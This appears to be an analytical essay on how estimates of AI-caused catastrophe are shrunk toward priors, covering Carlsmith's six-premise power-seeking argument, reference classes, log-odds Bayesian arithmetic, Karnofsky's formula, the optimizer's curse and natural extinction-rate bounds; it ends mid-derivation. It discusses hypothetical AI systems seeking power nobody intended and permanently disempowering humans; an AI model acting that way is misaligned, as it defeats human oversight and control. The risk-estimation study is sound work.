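# Choosing the prior toward which AI catastrophe estimates are shrunk

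## What is being shrunk, and toward what

Researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, so they mostly reason about how one could happen and assign probabilities to the steps. Their estimates differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists guesses by well-known figures that range from 0% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk).

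Some analysts treat any single estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe as noisy and move it part of the way toward a prior, the probability they held before considering that estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is routine in fields with plenty of data. It is much less comfortable for AI catastrophe, because analysts can choose among several quite different priors and the final number depends heavily on which one they pick.

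### An estimate made of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) contains a good example of an estimate to be shrunk. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (scientific research, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to see how power over humans would affect those plans. He worries that such systems might seek power nobody meant them to have. He breaks this worry into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column here shows the running product of these probabilities.

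| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
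| The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the product to 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. His updated figure, given in a May 2022 note, is above 10%.

This is an argument-based estimate, a probability reached by reasoning about how a catastrophe could happen rather than from the frequency of past cases. Carlsmith gives reasons for his individual numbers. For instance, he puts the fourth premise at 65%, and no higher, largely because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to react. But another careful person could read the same reasons and choose 40% or 85%, and no data set would show which of the two had misjudged.

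Multiplying the probabilities makes the problem worse. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 12%, while subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could confidently defend or dispute a shift of that size in the premises, yet it changes the result almost sevenfold. Carlsmith's own sensitivity tests, using low and high values for the premises, gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are salient. Outside reviewers asked by Open Philanthropy gave overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranging from 0.00002% to above 77%.

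Some of this spread comes from an unresolved theoretical dispute. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Growiec and Prettner list it among their reasons for expecting safe AI to be hard to achieve. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies to the leading defences and concludes that none of them establishes the claim in a form strong enough to support the argument. A reader who agrees with him should assign much lower probabilities to the third and fourth premises. The noise in the estimates therefore includes uncertainty about whether a main support of the argument holds, as well as imprecision in people's judgments.

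Shrinkage is much better suited to correcting random error than consistent bias. Carlsmith names several possible biases in his own method, which could push the estimate in different directions. People may fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. They may avoid very high probabilities, in which case each extra premise lowers the product too much. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound. The estimate might instead be too high, because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and he has a general sense that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. If the first three problems make the 5% too low, shrinking it toward a smaller prior will make it less accurate.

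Carlsmith writes that he has already tried, "hazily", to fold such outside doubts into his probabilities, so his estimate already includes some shrinkage. An analyst who applied the same doubts again through the prior would be double counting, which means using the same arguments or data in both the prior and the estimate.

### Shrinkage, with a batter

A baseball player with 16 hits in his first 40 at-bats is batting .400. Hardly anyone who follows the sport expects him to finish the season there, because 40 at-bats leave a lot of room for luck. If the league as a whole hits .250, a sensible forecast for him lies between the two averages but nearer the league's, perhaps around .270. If he were still batting .400 after 500 at-bats, the forecast should be much closer to .400. The forecaster moves a noisier record further toward the prior, which here is the league average.

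The league is the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to this one for their frequencies to inform it. Its average of .250 is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome (a hit) within the class. It is also the centre of the prior, the value toward which the forecaster moves the player's own record. The prior's width determines how much those ten games should change the forecast. They should barely change it if everyone in the league finished the season between .240 and .260, but should change it a good deal if finishing averages ran from .150 to .400.

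Now suppose the player is a pitcher, and pitchers in this league hit .130. He still has 16 hits, but the forecast should drop because the more fitting class has a lower average. Most of the difficulty with AI catastrophe estimates is likewise in choosing the right class. A statistician can also use thousands of finished baseball seasons to measure how far a ten-game average tends to stray from the final one, but nobody has finished AI futures against which to check an argument-based estimate in the same way.

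Four sources for the prior come up most often. The first is the natural extinction rate, the yearly probability that a species dies out from causes that predate modern technology. The second is the record of past technologies that looked threatening, none of which has destroyed humanity. The third is the fate of animals that met a more capable species, especially humans. The fourth is surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments, some of which include superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

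The choice matters a great deal. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) considered the first three of these sources and some less obvious ones, such as product recalls and incidents with existing AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking; his subject is AGI that surpasses them.) His priors for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700, depending on how he interpreted and combined the reference classes.

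Moving a 5% estimate halfway to the prior in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale that spreads out small probabilities) gives about 0.23% if the prior is 1 in 10,000 and about 9.3% if it is 1 in 6. In the second case, "shrinkage" makes the estimate larger. The choice of prior alone changes the result by a factor of about 40.

Freitas-Groff calls his survey a rough, non-academic exercise and offers the range as a starting point for further adjustment. He also addresses the complaint that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", where each side answers with the comparison it likes. He finds the complaint informative but not very damaging, because some comparisons are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to get a high or a low number. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which comparison to rely on.

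### Which event

The estimate and the prior have to be about the same event, but people compare figures for at least four different outcomes as if they were the same outcome.

Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all where a survey sets a threshold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters answered long-range questions about catastrophe. The tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists them alongside a figure from the prediction site Metaculus for an AI failure that kills more than 95% of people. Such a failure could leave almost 400 million of eight billion people alive. Both numbers appear under the heading of extinction risk, though a footnote explains the difference.

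An existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes both extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith describes it loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It's hard to see how anyone could count past cases of such a loss, because palaeontologists can date a species' disappearance from the fossil record but have no comparable record of species that lost their potential.

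Permanent disempowerment is the usual way for an existential catastrophe to happen without extinction. Humans survive but lose control of their future and can't regain it. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends partly on values, which is why the table above includes its last row. A reader who thinks AI systems might run a decent future could replace the 95% there with 50%, which would lower the product from 5.1% to 2.7% without changing any factual belief. None of Carlsmith's six premises gives a probability of extinction. His 5% is about disempowerment and its consequences, so anyone who quotes it as the chance that everyone dies is adding a premise.

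The last of the four is the death of a large share of humanity, which the tournament defines as more than 10% of all people dying within five years. A plague could kill a tenth of humanity and leave its long-term prospects intact, and disempowerment could in principle kill nobody, so this event need not coincide with the others. For AI as the cause, the median superforecaster in Hadshar's write-up gave 2.13% for the death of a tenth by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction, a ratio of between five and six. For 2030 the same group gave 0.01% and 0.0001%, a ratio of a hundred. So no fixed factor converts the probability of one event into that of the other, even for the same group of forecasters in the same tournament.

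Freitas-Groff's survey shows the same gap among priors. He also collected priors for takeover, by which he means the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would come to control. These ran from 5% to 60% and averaged about 16% to 26%, while the extinction priors averaged about 0.03% to 4%. He expects existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall somewhere between the two ranges. That is sensible, but it leaves a wide range of possible priors. Someone who wants to shrink an estimate of existential catastrophe can't simply use an extinction prior, which omits disempowerment and so will be too low. The takeover prior will be too high, since AI might control a great deal in a world that humans are happy with.

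### Which period

A yearly risk, a risk by 2100 and a risk per invention are different quantities. The first two are easy to convert into each other if the yearly risk stays constant. If the yearly probability is r, the chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − r, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance of a catastrophe within those n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

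The period from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 is 74 years. The yearly extinction rates that Freitas-Groff takes from Ord include 1 in 1,000,000 for a typical mammal species. The other two rates below, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000, appear in discussions of natural extinction as upper limits on the human rate.

| Yearly risk | Ten years | To the end of 2070 (44 years) | To the end of 2100 (74 years) |
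|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0044% | 0.0074% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.011% | 0.051% | 0.085% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.071% | 0.31% | 0.53% |

For rates this small, multiplying by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. The shortcut fails when the cumulative risk is large. A risk of 2% a year over 74 years comes to 78%, but multiplying gives 148%, which is impossible.

Assuming a constant rate is reasonable for asteroids but not for AI, since most of the danger in these arguments begins only once sufficiently advanced systems exist. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction was 0.38% by 2100, about 78 years after the tournament closed. Spread evenly, that would imply roughly 0.04% by 2030, but their median for 2030 was 0.0001%, some four hundred times less. (These are medians of separate questions, so the comparison is rough, but no reasonable allowance for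 that closes a gap of this size.) Scaling down a figure for 2100 is therefore a poor way to get a prior for 2030 or 2050. Similarly, Carlsmith's 5% averages about 0.1% a year over the fifty years to 2070, a thousand times the mammal rate, but his argument doesn't imply that the risk in any particular year is 0.1%.

To turn a risk per invention or per event into a risk by some date, the analyst also has to know how often the invention or event occurs. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that a wartime biological attack kills eight billion people at 0.0087% per attack. He counts six wartime biological attacks in two hundred years, or 0.03 a year, so the yearly risk is 0.00026%. Neither figure is more correct, but the per-attack figure would be the relevant one if a war had just begun and an attack were under way.

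He computes ten-year, fifty-year and per-event priors for AI separately for this reason, and he notes that the per-event prior is the better guide when most of the risk comes early. Most of the risk from AI may well come early. Some candidate priors are also per-event. The record of past technologies gives a chance per invention, and the fate of other species gives a chance per arrival of a more capable competitor, though the second also requires a guess about how fast AI would act compared with a biological species.

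### Which condition

Risk per invention leads straight to the last distinction, between the chance of catastrophe and the chance of catastrophe *given* that someone builds advanced AI. Write A for "someone builds advanced AI by the date in question" and C for an AI-caused catastrophe by that date. If C can't happen without A, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A).

Carlsmith's 5.1% is unconditional, so it already includes a 35% chance that such systems don't become feasible by 2070. The same estimates give a risk of 7.9% if the systems are feasible (5.1% divided by 0.65), and 9.9% if there are also incentives to build them.

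The tournament's organizers came close to asking about both versions. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had originally given a median probability of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave 1%. The domain experts went from 2% to 6%. Hadshar points out that the wording also changed. The original question named AI as the cause and set a threshold of 5,000 survivors, whereas the follow-up asked only about "human extinction". This could explain part of the increase.

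How much the condition matters depends on how likely advanced AI is, and opinion on that has shifted. When Carlsmith published his estimate in 2021, he gave advanced AI a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, and they cite expected dates from 2027 to 2047; the median Metaculus forecast in April 2026 was 2032. If dates like these are right, P(A) by 2100 is close to 1 and the conditional and unconditional risks are nearly equal, though the gap stays wide for someone who doubts the dates. An old unconditional estimate can therefore go out of date even if people's views of how dangerous the technology is haven't changed.

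### What happens when the units mix

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers how likely it is that AI will ever cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer is 5%. A critic compares this with the natural extinction rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and concludes that the researchers' estimate is 50,000 times too high.

But the rate covers one year, and the survey question has no end date. Over the 74 years to 2100, the rate comes to 0.0074%, which cuts the factor to about 680. The survey answer also covers disempowerment and the time after 2100. If, for illustration, a fifth of the 5% is for extinction and half of that falls before 2100, the researchers' figure for extinction by 2100 is 0.5%, about 68 times the natural rate over the same period. That is still a real disagreement, and the critic may be right about it. But most of the original factor of 50,000 came from comparing different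 time periods and outcomes, and an analyst who shrank the raw 5% toward the raw 1 in 1,000,000 would have carried that whole mismatch into the result.

Milder versions of this appear in published work. Growiec and Prettner cite Ord for a probability of "human extinction by 2100" of about one in six. As Hadshar records, Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, a broader event, over the hundred years from 2020. Growiec and Prettner also introduce p(doom), the popular name for these estimates, as typically the chance of extinction within this century, but later use it for extinction or permanent disempowerment. They list the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is for extinction alone, in the same column as much looser guesses by prominent individuals. This matters little to their paper, because they decline to predict p(doom) and ask what level of it a society should tolerate, but it would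 matter a lot to a reader who took a prior from that column.

The remedy is to write the target down before looking at any numbers. One workable target would be "AI-caused extinction, with fewer than 5,000 survivors, between 2027 and 2100, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI in that time". Carlsmith's 5.1% would have to be adjusted in two ways to match that target before it could be shrunk. The first is to multiply it by a guess at the share of his catastrophes that end in extinction. If that share were a third, 5.1% would become 1.7%. The second is to add the risk from the thirty years after 2070, which he says would raise the figure, though he doesn't say by how much.

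## How the arithmetic works

Suppose an analyst uses arguments to estimate a 10% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and wants to shrink that estimate toward a prior for the same event. Three possible centres for that prior are 0.0074%, the chance that a typical mammal species goes extinct naturally over 74 years; 4%, which one reading of the record of past technologies supports; and 5%, a common median answer among AI researchers.

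### A weighted average of log-odds

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and the base-10 logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, is −0.95. For a probability of 0.0074%, the log-odds are −4.13. One unit on this scale is a tenfold change in the odds, which for small probabilities is almost the same as a tenfold change in the probability.

The log-odds scale suits argument-based estimates because their errors tend to multiply, as in Carlsmith's chain of six premises. Averaging plain percentages would also make small priors indistinguishable, since the midpoint between 10% and either 0.0074% or one in a billion rounds to 5.0%. One drawback of log-odds is that an estimate of exactly 0%, such as the one Growiec and Prettner list for LeCun, becomes minus infinity and stays there when averaged with any finite value.

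Call the log-odds the analyst would like to know θ, and the log-odds of the estimate y. The standard model makes two assumptions:

- Before she sees the estimate, θ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and variance τ². Here m is the prior's centre and τ, the standard deviation, is its width.
- The estimate equals θ plus an error, and the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

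Bayes's rule tells her to multiply the prior density of θ by the probability density of the estimate given θ. Leaving out constants, the product is

exp[−(θ − m)²/(2τ²)] × exp[−(y − θ)²/(2σ²)].

The combined exponent is a quadratic in θ, so the product is another normal curve and its mean is at its peak. To find the peak, set the derivative of the exponent to zero:

(θ − m)/τ² = (y − θ)/σ².

Solving for θ gives

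θ = w·y + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight on the estimate is w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the prior variance and σ² is the noise variance. The posterior variance is wσ², which is smaller than both τ² and σ².

If τ and σ both equal 1, then w is 0.5 and the analyst moves the estimate halfway to the prior's centre. With the centre at 0.0074%, the halfway point between −0.95 and −4.13 is −2.54, which gives odds of about 0.0029 and a probability of 0.29%. The same steps give 6.4% with a prior centred on 4%, and 7.1% with one centred on 5%.

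### Noise in an estimate of something that happens once

AI will either cause extinction by 2100 or it won't, so nobody will ever observe a "true" probability of 3% and find that an estimate of 10% was seven points too high.

A workable substitute is the estimate that more work would produce. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, treats an option's true expected value as the one a person would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets a less demanding standard in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). He imagines the output of a model after its author has become better informed and added the missing parts, and he notes that this isn't a perfect model of reality. This restriction is essential for probabilities because a perfect model of the future would give 0% or 100%,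 and neither has finite log-odds.

θ is the log-odds that a better-informed analyst would give after years of checking the premises and hearing the objections, but without knowing how things turn out. The noise is the gap between her figure and the 10% estimate. Setting σ to 1 means the estimate falls within a factor of ten of her odds about two-thirds of the time. Before we apply a prior, this puts her figure roughly between 1.1% and 53%.

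That much noise is consistent with Carlsmith's sensitivity tests, which ran from about 1% to about 40% around a central 5%, or about one unit in each direction. Other evidence suggests more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The two most extreme respondents set that range, so it exaggerates the typical disagreement. But disagreement can also understate error, since a mistake that every expert shares wouldn't widen the range.

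### Changing the width

The next table keeps σ at 1 and the estimate at 10%. The fourth column converts the mean log-odds back into a probability. The last column gives the mean probability, which differs from the value in the fourth.

| Centre of prior | Width τ | Weight w | Probability at the mean log-odds | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0074% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.032% | 0.054% |
| 0.0074% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29% | 0.98% |
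| 0.0074% | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| 4% | 1 | 0.5 | 6.4% | 13% |
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 7.1% | 14% |

In the first row, the analyst is about two-thirds sure that the better-informed figure lies within a factor of three of 0.0074%. In the third row, she allows a factor of a hundred. This change alone raises the result in the fourth column from 0.032% to 2.5%, almost eighty times as much. Moving the centre from the mammal rate to the survey answer, with the width held at 1, multiplies the result by only about 25. People who argue over the centre of a prior without stating its width may be leaving out the more important choice.

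A more precise estimate raises the weight w, just as a wider prior does. If four analysts with independent errors each reached about 10%, averaging their estimates would cut the noise variance to a quarter, w would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the result would again be 2.5%. If all four had relied on the same doubtful premise, the extra three estimates would add little.

### Why the mean probability is higher

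Shrinking toward 0.0074% with a weight of 0.5 gives the analyst an estimate of 0.29%, but she is still uncertain. Her distribution for θ has a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts one standard deviation above 0.29% at 1.4% and one below at 0.056%. The average of those two values is 0.75%, well above 0.29%, because the step up is larger in percentage points than the step down. The mean probability over the whole distribution is 0.98%, and 0.29% is the median.

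Anyone who has to act on a single probability needs the mean. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 1% or a 99% chance of landing heads should bet as if the chance were 50%. By the same reasoning, the analyst in the second row of the table should bet as if the probability were 0.98%. If she announces 0.29% instead, she understates the risk by a factor of more than three on her own assumptions.

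The prior's mean is also higher than its median. With a median of 0.0074% and a width of 1, its mean is about 0.097%, thirteen times as high. But 0.0074% comes from counting extinctions, and it is more natural to read a frequency like that as a mean. To have a mean of 0.0074% with the same width, the prior needs a median of about 0.0005%. Shrinking the 10% toward this lower median and then taking the mean gives 0.28%, almost exactly what the simple formula gave.

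For small probabilities, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of about exp(2.65 × variance). Converting the prior's mean to a median therefore subtracts 2.65τ² from its natural logarithm, which lowers the logarithm of the shrunk figure by 2.65(1 − w)τ². Converting the shrunk median back to a mean adds 2.65wσ². The two corrections cancel because (1 − w)τ² equals wσ². An analyst can therefore put in a mean and read the result as an approximate mean, or put in a median and read it as a median, but it is an error to put in one and report the other. The cancellation is only rough when centres are as high as 4% or 5%.

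### Karnofsky's formula

Much of this reasoning reached the debate about catastrophic risk through charity evaluation. In his 2011 GiveWell post, *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, Karnofsky replied to donors who ranked charities by rough calculations of the good done per dollar. These donors admitted that the calculations were shaky but said they needed no adjustment because they were as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky answered that when a rough estimate is far from what one would normally expect, the difference is probably due to error, and donors should discount the estimate accordingly. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the algebra for him, which gives the same weighted average as above.

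Karnofsky took the argument furthest with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens some unimaginably large harm if refused. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can always name a harm big enough to make paying look worthwhile. Karnofsky supposes that the value of a person's actions has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Somebody then claims that one action has value X, and the claim is so rough that its error has standard deviation X as well. Putting m = 0, τ² = 1 and σ² = X² into the weight formula gives w = 1/(1 + X²), so the shrunk value is

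w·X = X/(X² + 1).

The shrunk estimate is 0.5 for X = 1, about 0.1 for X = 10, and about 0.001 for X = 1,000, so past a certain point a larger initial estimate produces a smaller shrunk one.

The result needs a normal prior centred on zero and a normal error that is right on average. It also needs the error to grow in step with the claim, and it depends mostly on this assumption. If the error stayed at a fixed size s, the shrunk value would be X/(1 + s²), which grows with X without limit. If the error grew as X raised to a power a, the shrunk value would fall as X became large only if a were more than one half. Karnofsky's assumption that the error grows in step with the claim is reasonable for a mugger, who can name any number he likes, but much less obvious for someone who reaches a high figure by careful work.

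Applying the formula unchanged to probabilities of extinction would be a mistake. Suppose the noise in an estimate always equalled its distance in log-odds from a centre of 0.0074%, with τ still at 1. An estimate of 10% would then shrink to 0.014% and an estimate of 50% to 0.013%, so the more alarmed forecaster would have slightly less influence. That could be right only if higher estimates were evidence of worse methods, to exactly the degree the formula requires.

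In his 2014 piece, Karnofsky writes that he does not advocate Bayesian adjustment of probability estimates, because outside views are usually about whether an action is a good idea rather than how likely a proposition is. He would shrink the estimated value of funding AI safety work and leave the probability used to calculate it unchanged. His reason is weaker here than in charity evaluation, because an extinction rate is an outside view about a probability. An analyst who trusts that rate can shrink her probability estimate toward it, but she can't cite Karnofsky as recommending this.

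### Estimates chosen for being large

Decision analysts arrived at shrinkage by another route. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, asked why projects so often disappoint the executives who approve them, even when the forecasts are honest. In their simplest case, an executive chooses among three options, all worth zero. Her estimate of each is right on average, with an error of standard deviation 1. She picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, and gets nothing. Muehlhauser reports that with thirty options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations.

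The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though less quickly than the paper first claimed. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the choice need not be a bad one, even though the estimate for the winning option is too optimistic.

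When some estimates are much noisier than others, choosing the highest one also often means choosing the wrong option. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The error in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities (w = 0.8) and 200 for the other, more speculative half (w = 0.2). The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and most of those charities were the wrong choice. Multiplying each estimate by its weight w before choosing saved more lives on average than choosing by the raw estimates.

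Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before comparing them. The raw estimates are right on average for a given true value, but the executive knows only the estimates, not the true values. She needs figures that are right on average for given estimates, and the shrunk figures are. She can then pick the largest, or any other, and expect no systematic disappointment, provided that her prior and her assumptions about the noise are right.

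A 10% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI may well have reached the analyst partly because it was high. Alarming estimates are repeated more often, and people ask about AI more than about supervolcanoes because somebody earlier ranked it as more dangerous. This selection is a good reason to shrink the 10%, but in this model the shrinkage already corrects for it, so subtracting a further amount would count it twice. Similarly, a sceptic who picks the lowest estimate in circulation should expect it to be too low.

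### Heavier tails

Nothing about AI requires the prior to be normal, and its shape matters a great deal for extreme estimates. With a normal prior and normal noise, the estimate moves toward the prior's centre by a fixed fraction of the gap between them. A heavy-tailed prior puts much more probability far from its centre, so an extreme estimate is more likely to reflect an extreme true value. The pull toward the centre therefore eventually weakens as the gap grows.

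To see the size of the effect, replace the normal prior in the running example with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Keep the centre at 0.0074%, keep the noise normal with σ = 1, and choose the Cauchy's scale so that half its probability lies within the same range as half the normal's. These are the results at the mean log-odds:

| Estimate | Normal prior | Cauchy prior |
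|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.85% | 20% |

Two analysts could agree on the centre and middle half of the prior and still shrink the same 50% estimate to values that differ by a factor of more than twenty. They would have trouble settling the disagreement because it is about how often very extreme cases occur, and few reference classes contain enough cases to show that.

Karnofsky replies that the argument doesn't depend on normal curves, because combining any prior with a very spread-out estimate leaves the prior almost unchanged. In his worked example, both the prior and the estimate have fat tails, and he uses medians because the tails made the means unrealistically high. He is right about estimates vague enough to be nearly uninformative, but the table shows that an estimate good to within a factor of ten isn't that vague. The shape of the noise also matters. As titotal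 points out, long tails in the errors make the optimizer's curse worse, while long tails in the true values make it milder, so an analyst who makes only one of the two heavy-tailed biases the result.

For AI, the case for a prior with heavier tails than a normal distribution's is fairly strong. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave extinction priors that differed by a factor of about 1,700, and someone unsure which class is right should leave non-negligible probability at both ends of that range. A mixture prior, which gives each candidate prior a weight, does this almost automatically.

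### Where the inputs come from

Shrinkage is easiest to justify when the prior comes from data. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error of estimates* (2020) describes how researchers can estimate a prior from a large collection of similar studies. No such collection exists for AI catastrophe. Even when an average is available, how strongly to shrink toward it can be a matter of taste. The GiveWell post describes BeerAdvocate, a site that rated beers as though each had ten extra reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one five-star review got 3.78, and a beer with a hundred got 4.88. The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

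A former GiveWell analyst makes the point much more forcefully in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He borrows the phrase "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means a simple solution to a hard problem that depends on something people don't usually have, which in this case is a well-grounded prior. Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely doesn't provide one, because not knowing a distribution is different from knowing that it is flat. Karnofsky suggests relying on an intuition formed from many reference classes, but this doesn't satisfy the analyst either. He says that if the intuition really amounted to a prior, Karnofsky could draw it and do the calculation.

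The noise level is also a guess. For charities, titotal points out that nobody observes true effects, so nobody can cleanly separate their spread from the spread of the errors, and that errors in similar evaluations tend to be correlated. Correcting an estimate with badly guessed inputs can do more harm than leaving it alone. These obstacles are all worse for extinction, where there isn't even a partial record of outcomes.

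The usual reply is that refusing to shrink still involves a guess. Taking the 10% at face value is the same as setting w to 1, which assumes either that the estimate has no noise or that the prior has unlimited width. In GiveWell's post, Karnofsky says it is a mistake to use a weak prior as a reason to take rough estimates literally, because people always have some relevant experience to draw on. This reply works against an analyst who wants to keep her 10%, but not against someone who declines to state any probability, which is closer to the former GiveWell analyst's position. It also doesn't justify quoting 0.29% as though the width of the prior were known. Someone unsure whether τ is 0.5 or 2 has grounds to report a range of 0.032% to 2.5%.

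Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the comments. The post's charts had a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. He argued that when a prior and an estimate barely overlap, one of them must be wrong, and averaging them hides the problem. The analyst can check for this by comparing the gap between the estimate and the prior's centre with the gap's expected standard deviation, which is √(τ² + σ²) if her prior and noise are right. In the running example the gap is 3.18 units. With τ = 1, a gap at least that large should occur about one time in forty, which is surprising but not absurd. With τ = 0.5, it should occur about one time in 220. An analyst with the narrow prior who receives an honest estimate of 10% therefore has some reason to doubt the prior before she uses it to get 0.032%.

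### Updating by likelihood ratio

An analyst can also leave other people's estimates aside and ask how strongly the evidence itself favours catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and Bayes's rule in odds form is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Raising a prior of 0.0074% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 136, and raising it to 10% takes about 1,500. Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the evidence is independent given whether the claim is true, but the arguments about AI overlap heavily.

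In this form, shrinking the 10% toward 0.0074%, with weight w on the 10%, gives the same result as updating the 0.0074% by a likelihood ratio of 1,500 to the power w. That ratio is about 4 for w = 0.2, 39 for w = 0.5 and 350 for w = 0.8. An analyst who finds it hard to choose a weight may find it easier to judge whether the evidence for AI extinction is closer to 4-to-1 or 350-to-1.

The two methods give different results when the prior changes. With a prior centred on 4% and w = 0.5, shrinkage gives 6.4%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. But if the arguments themselves have a likelihood ratio of 39 to 1, that ratio applies to any prior, and it would take the analyst from 4% to 62%. Shrinkage treats Carlsmith's 10% as an estimate of the answer, so it can't raise a lower prior above 10%, whereas a likelihood ratio can. Carlsmith's figure already reflects his background beliefs,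 so it should go into a weighted average. Multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for his arguments makes sense only for an analyst who can judge those arguments separately from his conclusion.

The likelihood ratio has an upper limit, which supports the sceptics' case. Its numerator is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence in a world where AI doesn't kill everyone. If equally persuasive arguments would appear in one in ten such worlds, they can multiply the odds by at most 10, raising a prior of 0.0074% to at most 0.074%. Justifying 10% would require evidence that appears in no more than one in 1,500 such worlds. Given how readily people have predicted the end of the world, arguments alone probably can't meet that standard.

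Ordinary evidence can produce ratios of that size, however. A newspaper that prints last night's lottery numbers provides evidence worth millions to one, and readers rightly believe it. The evidence about AI also includes more than arguments. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks, and none of the mammals behind the 0.0074% faced anything similar. If that fact accounts for most of the 1,500, the analyst is no longer reasoning about ordinary mammals and needs a base rate for species in humanity's position.

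## Natural extinction rates and the record of mass deaths

Humanity has never gone extinct, so its past offers no extinctions from which to calculate a base rate, but it does offer a very long record of survival. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could have been before such long survival became implausibly unlikely. The bound covers all natural hazards together, including asteroids, volcanoes, diseases and any that nobody has thought of.

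### A limit from survival

The paper assumes that a species faces a constant extinction rate μ per year, which is a good approximation for many groups in the fossil record. The probability that the species lasts at least t years is then e^(−μt). If t is humanity's age, this is also the likelihood of μ, the probability that humans would have lasted this long if μ were the true rate.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the likelihood of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. It makes little sense to believe in a rate that needs so much luck when lower rates need almost none. To get a limit, the authors pick a likelihood L at which they are willing to reject a rate and solve e^(−μt) = L, which gives

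μ = ln(1/L)/t.

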